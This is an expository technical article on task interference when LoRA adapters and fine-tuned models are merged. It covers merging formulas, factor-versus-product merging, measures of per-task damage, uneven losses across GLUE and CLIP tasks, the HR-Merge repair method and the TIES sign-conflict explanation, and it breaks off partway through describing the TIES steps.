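# Task interference when separately fine-tuned adapters are merged

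## How adapters are trained and merged

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The networks usually start from the same large pretrained *base model*, which different people have fine-tuned, or trained further, on different tasks. Fine-tuning methods that need less compute produce an *adapter*, a small module that changes the base model's behaviour for one task and leaves the original weights unchanged. Adding several adapters to one copy of the base model gives a *merged model* that should handle all their tasks. It often handles most of them slightly worse than the separate adapters did, and one or two far worse. *Task interference* is the drop in performance on one task caused by adding the adapters for the others. Researchers disagree about why it concentrates on a few tasks, and their explanations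 depend on what an adapter contains and what merging does to it.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task costs another complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns a small correction beside it:

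W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = s·BA

The input factor A has r rows, each as long as the layer's input. The output factor B has r columns, each as long as the layer's output. Each row of A measures how strongly one direction is present in the input, and the layer adds the matching column of B to its output in proportion to that strength. The rank r is the number of these pairs. The scale s equals α/r, where α is a constant the experimenter picks before training. Dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. A starts at random values and B at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model.

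*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and an adapter of rank 8. The full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. The adapter needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4, and the file for one task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

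The explanation for why so few numbers suffice is partly conjecture. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that a few directions account for most of it. They drew on earlier evidence that pretrained language models still learn well when training is restricted to a small random subspace of their weights. Their own results were consistent with the hypothesis. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank is 12,288. On RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model, LoRA trained 0.8 million parameters and averaged 89.0 on a standard set of language tasks, against 88.9 for fine-tuning all 355 million. The rank needed does vary by task, however. *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks* (2026) attributes this to how far a domain shifts the base model and how much training data the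 domain has.

In a typical recent set-up, Zhu, Li and Cai trained rank-16 adapters on 3,000 examples per task for two passes over the data, with a pair of factors on each of seven weight matrices per layer (*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, 2026). *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when every adapter in a study changes the same matrices, their updates are in the same places whatever the tasks are.

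After training, one can compute s·BA and add it to W₀. The resulting model has the same size and speed as the base model. The s·BA products for all the matrices together make up the adapter's *weight update*, also called a "task vector" or "delta" in the literature. The base model with only one task's update applied is that task's *expert*.

### From several updates to one model

People merge adapters mainly to have one model to serve. *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks* argues that deploying the experts together multiplies the cost of running them. This somewhat overstates the problem for LoRA. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred GPT-3 adapters plus one base model take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies, and a server can swap adapters quickly. But something still has to decide which adapter each request needs, and requests for different tasks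 are hard to batch together once an adapter has been added to the base weights.

Merging is also attractive because it needs only the weights. It avoids pooling the training data and joint retraining, which *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) describes as expensive and liable to damage skills the model already has. When the data are available, joint training can still be a much better choice. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, using a separate adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles. They then asked for facts from the articles without showing the text. In collections of 16 or more articles, merges kept 12% to 16% of the separate adapters' gain over the base model, which the test could not distinguish from no gain. One adapter trained on all the articles together kept 94%.

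Most merging methods are variations on one formula:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λ_NΔ_N

Here θ₀ is the base weights, Δᵢ is the weight update for task i, and λᵢ is its *coefficient*. The sum works only because the updates share a starting point. A network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so averaging two networks trained from scratch mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuning from a shared base model keeps the units in correspondence, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, add that it tends to keep the models in one connected region of low loss.

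Plain averaging gives each of the N updates a coefficient of 1/N. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). This method adds the updates and multiplies the sum by a single coefficient λ, tuned on held-out data. In their experiments with fully fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text, merges of two tasks kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the individual fine-tuned models, and the best merge of eight tasks kept 91.2%. Later methods such as TIES and DARE set some of the values in each update to zero before combining the updates.

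With one update, λ = 1 gives the expert and λ = 0 gives the base model. With several, a common coefficient sets how far the merged model moves from the base. Because it scales every update equally, it cannot increase a task's own update relative to the sum of the others. Pulici and colleagues calculate this ratio for updates that are nearly orthogonal, as theirs were. The other N − 1 updates then add up to a change about √(N − 1) times the size of a single update. A task's own update is as large as this sum when two adapters are merged, and about a fifth as large when 25 are. *Scaling Laws in Model Merging*, an undergraduate thesis on LoRA models, found that the best coefficient for task arithmetic falls as more models are merged.

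Averaging eight adapters scales each to one eighth of its trained strength. This dilution might remove much of a task's gain even if no other adapter were present. Running the task's adapter alone with a coefficient of one eighth would show how much of the gain is lost this way. Without this check, a reported loss combines the effects of dilution and interference.

### Adding products or adding factors

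For LoRA the formula leaves a choice open, because each update comes as two factors. One way is to multiply out each adapter and add the products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ (leaving out the scale s). The other is to add the factors first and multiply afterwards. This is convenient, since the result is again a pair of thin matrices of the original size, but it produces more than the two updates:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

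The last two terms are mixed products. B₂A₁ projects the input onto the first adapter's input directions and maps the result to the second adapter's output directions, although B₂ and A₁ were never trained together.

Two rank-1 adapters on a 2×2 matrix are enough to show the effect. In adapter 1, A₁ is the row (1, 0) and B₁ is the column (1, 0), so it uses only the first input and changes only the first output. In adapter 2, A₂ is the row (0, 1) and B₂ is the column (0, 1), so it uses only the second input and changes only the second output.

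| Update | First row | Second row | Output for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁A₁ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| B₂A₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | (0, 0) |
| B₁A₂ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| B₂A₁ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | (0, 1) |
| Products added | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | (1, 0) |
| Factors added | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | (1, 1) |

Only adapter 1 responds to the input (1, 0), so adding the products gives the same output as adapter 1 alone. Adding the factors instead gives (1, 1), because adapter 1's input factor now also activates adapter 2's output factor. The error is larger for the input (1, −1), where adding the products gives (1, −1) and adding the factors gives zero.

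The mixed products are also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both A₂ and B₂ leaves adapter 2 unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel in the product, but multiplying the summed factors now gives a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Separately trained adapters differ in the orientation of their factors in this way, and *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) notes that averaging the factors directly can make them cancel. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024), which introduced the KnOTS method, merges only full updates because one adapter's B is not guaranteed to suit the output of another adapter's A.

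*LoRA Merging with SVD*, a 2025 workshop paper by Tang, Yadav and colleagues, compared the two routes. Adding factors ("direct merging") saved memory but performed worse, which they attributed to the mixed products. Adding products ("multiplied merging") performed better but takes more memory because the result can have a higher rank. In the example above, the sum of the products has rank 2, although each adapter had rank 1, and in general N adapters of rank r can need rank N·r. To reduce the rank, they used singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces ordered by size. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank r. They report that this combines the performance of multiplied merging with the memory savings of direct merging.

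In principle, compression can erase a task. If adapter 2 in the example were slightly weaker than adapter 1, cutting the sum to rank 1 would delete adapter 2 completely and leave adapter 1 intact. *Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) criticizes merging first and compressing later for treating the rank limit as an afterthought. In practice, the loss can be small. When Pulici and colleagues merged 32 adapters, the eight directions they kept held only 38% of the averaged update, measured by squared singular values. Yet when the model was given the article, compression lowered performance by at most 3.4 points of the experts' score at any merge size.

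The gap between the two routes is harder to attribute to the mixed products than *LoRA Merging with SVD* suggests, because averaging the factors also shrinks each adapter's own product. With two adapters, averaging halves both A and B, so each adapter's product is scaled to a quarter, whereas averaging the products directly scales it to a half. With N adapters, the scales are 1/N² and 1/N. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives the general form for two adapters, in which merging the factors with coefficients λ and 1 − λ scales the adapters' own products by λ² and (1 − λ)². Pulici and colleagues observe that the workshop comparison, which used rank-16 adapters for eight vision tasks, includes both this shrinkage and the mixed products.

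They had made the same mistake. Their factor merges seemed to fall from 82% of the experts' score with four articles to 62% with 32, and they attributed the decline to merging factors. When they divided each sum of factors by √N instead of N, which restores each adapter's own update to a weight of 1/N, the decline disappeared. With this scaling, the factor merge stayed within about two points of the uncompressed average of products at every size from four adapters upwards.

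This result does not show that the mixed products are harmless in general. These scores come from questions asked with the article provided, where an adapter trained on a different article recovered 82% of the gain. Mixing may do little harm when adapters behave so similarly. Pulici and colleagues also cite a comparison at matched scale from *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), where the mixed products lowered performance by about ten points across eight vision tasks. They suspect that the loss depends on how similar the adapters are, but have not tested this.

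Many users use whichever method their software provides. In version 0.18.1 of PEFT, a library for training and combining adapters, the linear merge gives each update its proper weight but also includes the mixed products. The concatenation option stacks the factors side by side, which leaves the mixed products out. *Latent Merger* (2026) still includes both factor averaging, with each factor weighted by 1/N, and the SVD-compressed average of products as baselines. A score for "averaged" LoRA adapters is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which average the experimenters used.

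### Three meanings of "interference"

The literature uses "interference" for at least three things, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about another.

The simplest measure is lost performance. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, divide the merged model's score on a task by the expert's score and subtract one, so a fall from 80 to 60 is a loss of 25%. Here, task interference means the part of this loss that the other merged adapters cause.

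Other work defines interference as conflict between the weights, which can be computed without running the model. Two updates may push the same weight in opposite directions, or in the same direction by very different amounts. Cao and colleagues use four measures of such conflict. One is the share of weights on which two updates differ in sign. Another is cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates that point in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates that point in opposite directions. Whether these measures predict lost performance has to be tested, because two updates can conflict on thousands of weights that neither task depends on.

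The word can also refer to activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, runs the same prompt through the base model, two experts and the merged model, and compares their hidden states, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. These states are h₀, h₁, h₂ and h₁₂, respectively. If each adapter only added its own shift, h₁₂ would equal h₁ + h₂ − h₀. The difference, h₁₂ − h₁ − h₂ + h₀, is the *activation cross-term*. Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea to the model's final output. They predict the merged model's next-word probabilities from the two experts' separate shifts and measure how far the actual probabilities differ from the prediction, over a grid of coefficients from 0 to 1.2.

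The activation cross-term is distinct from the mixed products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, and it arises even when a merge correctly adds each adapter's own product, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Within a single weight matrix the shifts add, because (W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂)x = W₀x + Δ₁x + Δ₂x. But the next matrix receives an input that both adapters have already altered, so adapter 1's change there also acts on the shift that adapter 2 made earlier. The network's nonlinear steps cause further departures from additivity. A large cross-term is not necessarily harmful, and one adapter's shift could ruin the other's task even with a cross-term of zero.

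## How damage to each task is measured and how unevenly it falls

Researchers measure damage to a task by comparing the merged model's test score with that of the expert, the base model or both, and the choice can change which task looks worst. How they combine the tasks into one figure also matters, because an average can hide uneven damage. An average loss of 10% across eight tasks could mean that every task lost 10%, or that one lost 80% and the rest lost nothing, which would leave the merged model close to useless on that task.

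### Measures for one task

The table applies the five common measures to two invented tasks. On task A, the base model scores 50, the expert 90 and the merged model 70. On task B, they score 85, 90 and 80.

| Measure | Formula | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | expert − merged | 20 | 10 |
| Normalised accuracy | merged ÷ expert | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| Relative loss | 1 − merged ÷ expert | 22.2% | 11.1% |
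| Retained gain | (merged − base) ÷ (expert − base) | 50% | −100% |
| Drop against the base model | base − merged | −20 (a gain) | 5 |

The merged model is worse at task B than the base model, even though the first three measures show less damage to task B.

The drop in percentage points is the easiest measure to read, but equal drops can mean unequal damage. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% triples the errors, while a fall from 20% to 10% halves the correct answers.

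Normalised accuracy divides by the expert's score to put tasks on one scale. For a merge of two models, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, average the two ratios:

½ × (merged score on A ÷ expert's score on A + merged score on B ÷ expert's score on B)

The main weakness of normalised accuracy is that it ignores the base model's starting accuracy. *HR-Merge* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on eight image-classification tasks. The base model averaged 48.1% and the fully fine-tuned experts 90.5%, so the base model had about 53% of the experts' accuracy before any fine-tuning. Plain averaging of the experts' weights reached 65.3%, for a normalised accuracy of 72.6%, but it kept only 17.2 of the 42.4 points that fine-tuning had added, or 41%.

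Weak experts also raise normalised accuracy, because the merged model's accuracy is divided by theirs. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) compares two ways of merging eight fully fine-tuned CLIP models, adding the updates either to the ordinary network or to a linear approximation of it. The linear version had lower average accuracy (57.1% against 71.4%) but higher normalised accuracy (81.9% against 76.5%), because its single-task scores were also lower.

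Errors in the expert's score also carry over. Huang and colleagues found that the usual evaluation folder for DTD, a set of texture photographs, reuses training images. The same expert scored 97.7% on that folder and 79.2% on the official test images. Three earlier merging papers built on the affected code. It may also be impossible for any single model to reach 100% of the experts' accuracy. Huang and colleagues quote figures from earlier work in which one ViT-B/32 trained jointly on all eight tasks averaged 88.9%, against 90.5% for the separate experts.

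Relative loss has the same faults. Cao and colleagues write losses as negative numbers and define relative loss as lying between −100% and 0, but their results include positive values because some of their merged models beat the expert.

Retained gain takes the base model into account. It suited Pulici and colleagues' Wikipedia adapters, which helped a lot, but it breaks down when an adapter helps little or not at all. Zhu had decided in advance to express the damage from merging as a fraction of the expert's advantage over the base model, but neither expert scored higher than the base model. On the code test the expert scored 0.917 and the base model 0.958, and on the maths test both scored 0.875. Although the adapters changed the model's next-word probabilities a great deal, the tests could detect only a collapse and not an improvement.

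The formula gives worse results a higher score when its denominator is negative. In one of three training runs, merging six adapters at a coefficient of 1.5 cut the code score to 0.403. The retained gain would be (0.403 − 0.958) ÷ (0.917 − 0.958), or about 1,350%. The formula would divide by zero on the maths test. Zhu recorded the planned test as failed and instead reported raw drops in score, which averaged 0.49 on code across the three runs.

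A small positive gain is nearly as much of a problem, because dividing by it turns a difference of a few test problems into a large change in retained gain. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports that a public maths adapter raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, by about one point, or five problems. A merge of this adapter with three others ended six problems below the base model, and a gentler merge of the same four ended eight problems above it. The retained gain would be roughly −120% in the first case and 160% in the second.

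Aharon and colleagues measure against the unmerged base model to check whether merging damages skills it already had. They added four public adapters (for maths, code, general language tasks and medicine) at full strength. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It also fell from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 15.4% to 14.2% on MATH-500.

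A single adapter could have caused these drops, so they don't by themselves show task interference. To check, Aharon and colleagues ran the adapters singly. Of the six combinations of adapter and test, three lowered the score and only the maths adapter on MATH-500 clearly raised it. No single adapter improved GSM8K. When they halved the coefficients of all four adapters, GSM8K recovered to 70.5% but HumanEval only to 56.1%. Interpreting a drop from the base model requires these single-adapter scores, just as interpreting a drop from the expert requires a check for dilution.

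### Counting changed answers

All of these measures need the correct answers, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed one that needs only the questions. It tests for a property they call *weight disentanglement*. According to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), a merged model has this property if it behaves on each task's data as if it contained only that task's update, and behaves like the base model on data from none of the tasks.

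The *disentanglement error* measures how far two merged updates depart from this:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = E₁[d(f(x; θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂))] + E₂[d(f(x; θ₀ + λ₂Δ₂), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂))]

Here f(x; θ) is the answer that a model with weights θ gives to input x. E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of task 1 and task 2, and d is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. The error is therefore the share of task 1 answers that change when update 2 is added, plus the share of task 2 answers that change when update 1 is added. It ranges from 0 to 2.

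Disentanglement error compares the merged model with each update applied alone at the same coefficient, so it excludes the effect of dilution, which the other measures include. If averaging weakened the adapters but they did not interfere with one another, normalised accuracy could be poor while the disentanglement error was zero.

For the same reason, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that a model with no disentanglement error can still perform badly on a task if the scaled update performs badly by itself. Error can also be high without any loss of accuracy. Suppose an expert and a merged model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but make their 20 mistakes on different questions. Their answers differ on 40 questions, although their accuracy is the same. Because the error adds the two tasks together, it does not show which one was damaged. It is measured only on inputs from those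 two tasks, so it cannot detect damage to the base model's other skills.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed this error for pairs of fully fine-tuned CLIP models over a grid of coefficients. It was small near the base model and grew when both coefficients exceeded 1. They think this is why the best coefficient in task arithmetic is usually below 1. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) still uses the measure to evaluate a training method designed to keep the error low, and finds the remaining errors mostly at coefficients above 1. The paper adds that nobody uses such coefficients in practice. That is true of people who want a working model, but Zhu had to raise the coefficient to 1.5 to produce the collapse described above.

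### Eight language tasks in one model

Cao and colleagues ran the broadest test of how losses spread over tasks. They fine-tuned eight base models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and T5 families, ranging from a few hundred million to 14 billion parameters, separately on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They then merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each base model by five methods: averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP, which interpolates between models along an arc.

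The paper does not state whether adapters or all the weights were trained for the GLUE tasks. It mentions LoRA only for a separate set of public adapters. The GLUE results are therefore evidence about merging fine-tuned models, but they may not be evidence about merging adapters.

With averaging, the mean relative loss ran from 13.7% for Qwen2.5-3B to 29.0% for T5-Base. For half of the base models, the standard deviation across tasks was larger than the mean. Losses below zero are rare, so a standard deviation that large implies a few very bad tasks among many good ones. The averaged Qwen2.5-7B model shows this task by task:

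| Task | What the model must judge | Expert | Merged | Drop in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 86.1 | 82.5 | 3.6 | 4.2% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence supports another | 90.8 | 86.1 | 4.7 | 5.1% |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 88.0 | 74.0 | 14.0 | 15.9% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 95.3 | 88.3 | 7.0 | 7.4% |
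| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 88.0 | 63.2 | 24.8 | 28.2% |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 89.9 | 88.1 | 1.8 | 2.0% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 96.0 | 94.5 | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 78.9 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 75.0% |

The eight accuracy losses add up to 139.4, which gives a mean of 17.4%. Only MRPC's loss was close to the mean. Six tasks lost less, and the median loss was about 6%. WNLI accounts for 54% of the total, and without it the mean falls to 9.2%, so the mean of all eight is a poor measure of the typical loss.

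Three other summaries show the imbalance better: the loss on the worst task (75.0%), the mean loss over the worst quarter of tasks, here WNLI and QQP (51.6%), and the standard deviation of the losses (23.3 percentage points). Each can mislead on its own. The standard deviation would be zero if every task lost nothing, but also if every task lost 90%. The mean over the worst quarter is more stable than the loss on the worst task, but it can include undamaged tasks if only one was badly damaged.

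The worst-task score comes from a single test, which may be small. WNLI's public validation set has 71 questions, and the scores in the table are consistent with 56 correct answers before merging and 14 after. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, but each question is worth 1.4 points, so small differences between merging methods on WNLI mean little. A score of 19.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing on two-choice questions, which suggests systematic errors rather than a simple loss of knowledge.

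WNLI also distorts the comparison between model sizes. The table below gives the averaging results for the three Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | WNLI loss | Mean without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7% | 6.9% | 48.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 6.3% | 75.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.0% | 7.4% | 85.0% | 9.6% |

Merging damaged the typical task about equally at every model size. The mean damage was greater in larger models, but nearly all of that increase came from 71 questions about pronouns.

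The losses also depended on the merging method. On Qwen2.5-7B, task arithmetic and SLERP gave nearly the same results as averaging. TIES protected MNLI and RTE slightly better, but it raised the loss on CoLA from 4.2% to 27.7% and on MRPC from 15.9% to 37.0%, and WNLI still lost 78.6%. DARE did far more damage, with a mean loss of 62.6%, and scores on CoLA and SST-2 fell to zero. WNLI, which had the largest loss under the other four methods, had the second-smallest of the eight tasks under DARE, at 44.6%.

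### Twenty-five groups of adapters

Cao and colleagues picked 64 LoRA adapters at random from Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection trained on Mistral-7B. They formed 25 groups of eight and merged each group by averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference answer. In about two thirds of the groups, the worst task lost more than 30%. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its expert.

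They give every task's loss for three of the groups. The averaging results have the same shape as the GLUE merge:

| Merge of eight | Mean loss | Median loss | Second-largest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA group (a) | 13.0% | 5.9% | 16.5% | 78.0% |
| LoRA group (b) | 21.8% | 11.2% | 40.2% | 75.8% |
| LoRA group (c) | 15.2% | 10.7% | 18.6% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on GLUE | 17.4% | 6.3% | 28.2% | 75.0% |

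In groups (a) and (c), one task lost more than three times as much as any other. Losses were less concentrated in group (b), where a second task fell 40% and a third fell 30%. Group (a) also contains a task on which the merged model beat the expert by 17%. This gain lowers the group's mean loss by about two points, so the mean partly hides the large loss on the worst-affected task.

The two-thirds figure could arise even if most adapters merge well. Suppose that 8 of the 64 adapters were fragile and collapsed whichever adapters they were merged with. A random group of eight would then include at least one of them 68% of the time, and larger groups would include one more often. Whether fragility is a property of the individual adapter is disputed. *Will it Merge?* (2026) tries to measure it with a mergeability score based on many merges, whereas Cao and colleagues attribute collapse to incompatible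 internal representations.

### From 8 to 20 tasks

Huang and colleagues measured how accuracy on the worst task changes as more tasks are merged. They used three versions of CLIP (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14) and merged models for 8, 14 and 20 image-classification tasks, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. The models were fully fine-tuned, so the results do not come from adapters. The table shows results for DC-Merge, a 2026 method that works on the main directions of each weight update. All figures are normalised accuracy in percent, except the spread, which is the standard deviation across tasks in percentage points.

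| Model | Tasks | Mean | Worst quarter | Worst task | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 93.3 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 14 | 90.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 | 6.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 88.5 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 7.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 2.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 4.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 20 | 91.0 | 80.6 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 1.2 |
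| ViT-L/14 | 14 | 96.5 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 95.7 | 91.7 | 89.6 | 3.1 |

When the number of merged tasks rose from 8 to 20, the mean fell by about 5 points on both ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, but the worst task fell by 16 points on ViT-B/32 and 24 on ViT-B/16. The spread more than doubled on all three models. Judged by the mean alone, a 20-task merge would seem only slightly worse than an 8-task merge.

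However, the minimum can fall either because a task gets worse as others are added to the merge or because a harder task joins. The individual scores show both. On ViT-B/32, the worst of the 20 tasks is Cars, which requires recognising makes and models of car. Cars was one of the original eight tasks, all of which had kept at least 88%. It now kept 72%, so adding twelve tasks lowered its score by at least 16 points. On ViT-B/16, the worst is KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters added only at the last step. It kept 68.5%, but it was never in a smaller merge, so there is no earlier score to show how much adding tasks harmed it.

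Merging may damage adapters more than fully fine-tuned models. Huang and colleagues also applied DC-Merge to eight rank-16 LoRA adapters for ViT-B/32, trained for the same eight tasks. Mean normalised accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 93.3% for the fully fine-tuned models, and the worst task kept 54.7% of its expert's accuracy, compared with 88.0%. The comparison is loose because the adapters came from a different research group and their experts were weaker before merging. The losses were also more widespread. Three of the eight tasks lost a third or more of their expert's accuracy, one lost less than 1%, and no single task dominated the total loss as WNLI did.

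### Repairing the harmed tasks

Most of the accuracy that tasks lose in a merge can be restored without retraining. Huang and colleagues tested this with the *residual*, which is a task's own weight update minus the merged update. On ViT-B/32 with eight tasks, they added the largest 10% of values by magnitude in a task's residual to the merged model, then tested that task alone. Repeating this for each task raised mean normalised accuracy from 93.3% to 99.1%. With 20% of the values, it reached 99.8%.

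That result comes from eight separately patched models, but the goal is a single model for all eight tasks. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested each patch on the other seven tasks. Each patch raised accuracy on its own task, by 5.1 points on average, but lowered it on every other task, by an average of 11.7 points across the 56 combinations. The patch for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lowered accuracy on a traffic-sign task by 27.9 points.

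Their repair method, HR-Merge, looks for a compromise in four steps:

1. Merge the updates as usual and measure each task's relative loss on validation data, counting a gain as zero. Huang and colleagues call this the task's "headroom".
2. Multiply each task's residual by a weight that grows with its headroom, so the most harmed tasks count most.
3. Merge the weighted residuals by a merging method, normally the original one, instead of simply adding them.
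4. Add the result to the merged model at the strength that gives the best validation score. Zero is one of the options, so the method can decline to change anything.

With DC-Merge the repair raised the worst-task figure in all nine fully fine-tuned settings. The size of the improvement varied enormously:

| 20-task merge | Mean before | Mean after | Worst task before | Worst task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
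| ViT-B/32 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 76.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 68.5 | 80.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 89.9 |

On ViT-B/16, accuracy on KMNIST rose by 16.5 points, so it was no longer the worst task. The mean barely changed because the repair improved ten of the 20 tasks at the expense of the other ten. The median change was zero, and most of the declines were no more than 1.4 points. Someone who cares about the worst task would readily accept this trade, which is hard to see from the mean alone.

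The improvement seems to come from targeting the harmed tasks. When Huang and colleagues kept the same weights but assigned them to tasks at random, the average gain on the 20-task ViT-B/16 merge shrank from 0.92 points to 0.02. On the eight-task merges, using the same number of validation runs to search for a better coefficient for the original merge produced no gain. But the gains depend heavily on a few tasks, especially SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Without SVHN, the mean change was clearly positive in only four of the nine settings.

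Language adapters gave a similar result on a smaller scale. Huang and colleagues used a version of TIES adapted to LoRA to merge six rank-16 adapters for LLaMA-3 8B, each trained to judge how two sentences relate. Each task kept its own output layer, so the merge had less to reconcile than it would in a model that answers in text. Five tasks kept at least 92% of their expert's accuracy, and QNLI kept 83.6%. The repair raised QNLI to 90.0%, recovering about two fifths of its loss. The mean rose from 93.3% to 94.3%, entirely because of the gain on QNLI. In a repeat run, the other five tasks showed no measurable change on average.

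The vision adapters were harder to improve. Huang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of merging method and LoRA representation on the eight ViT-B/32 adapters. In seven of them, the repair strength selected on validation was zero, which left the merge unchanged. In the best-known successful case, a merge with a mean of 76.4%, the repair raised the worst task from 50.9% to only 53.6%. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, gained about 10 points, and the traffic-sign task lost 7.

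## First explanation: weight changes that cancel each other

If training on one task raises a weight by 0.5 and training on another lowers it by 0.5, adding the two updates leaves the weight where it started, and both tasks lose a change they may have needed. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, gave this explanation its standard form and built a merging method on it. They also described a second problem, dilution by noise. Training shifts many weights slightly with little effect on the task. If one task needs a large change to a weight and the other updates hold values near zero there, averaging shrinks the large change.

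### Evidence for the idea

Yadav and colleagues tested both claims on eleven adapters for T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They used (IA)³ adapters, which rescale the model's activations with learned vectors, rather than LoRA. When they kept only the largest 20% of the values in each update and reset the rest, average performance stayed about the same. Performance fell steadily as they reversed the signs of more of those large values, but reversing the signs of the smallest 80% had little effect.

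Their best evidence comes from training one adapter jointly on all eleven tasks and using the signs of its weight changes to resolve every sign conflict between the separate adapters. This raised the merged model's average score from 66.4 to 72.0, slightly above the separate adapters (71.4) and close to the joint adapter (73.1).

This evidence is impressive but weaker than it looks. The joint adapter's signs contain information about how to reconcile the tasks that is normally unavailable when merging, and an average over eleven tasks does not show how much the worst one recovered. The reversal test is also harsher than merging, because reversing a change moves the weight by twice the size of the change, whereas averaging usually just shrinks the change.

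The methods developed from this view are still widely used. Song and Zheng count TIES and DARE among the techniques that made merging a mainstream part of language-model development. The view has been less successful as an explanation of collapse.

### TIES on three adapters and four weights

TIES works in three steps. In the invented example below, brackets mark the values that the first step removes.

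| Weight | Maths adapter | Code adapter | Medicine adapter | Plain average | Elected sign | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | (−0.1) | (0.1) | 0.30 | + | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.13 | + | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0.1) | 0.8 | (0.1) | 0.33 | + | 0.8 |
| 4 | (−0.1) | (0.1) | 0.6 | 0.20 | + | 0.6 |

1. **Trim.** Keep the largest values in each update, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. The example keeps two of four. Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping 20%.
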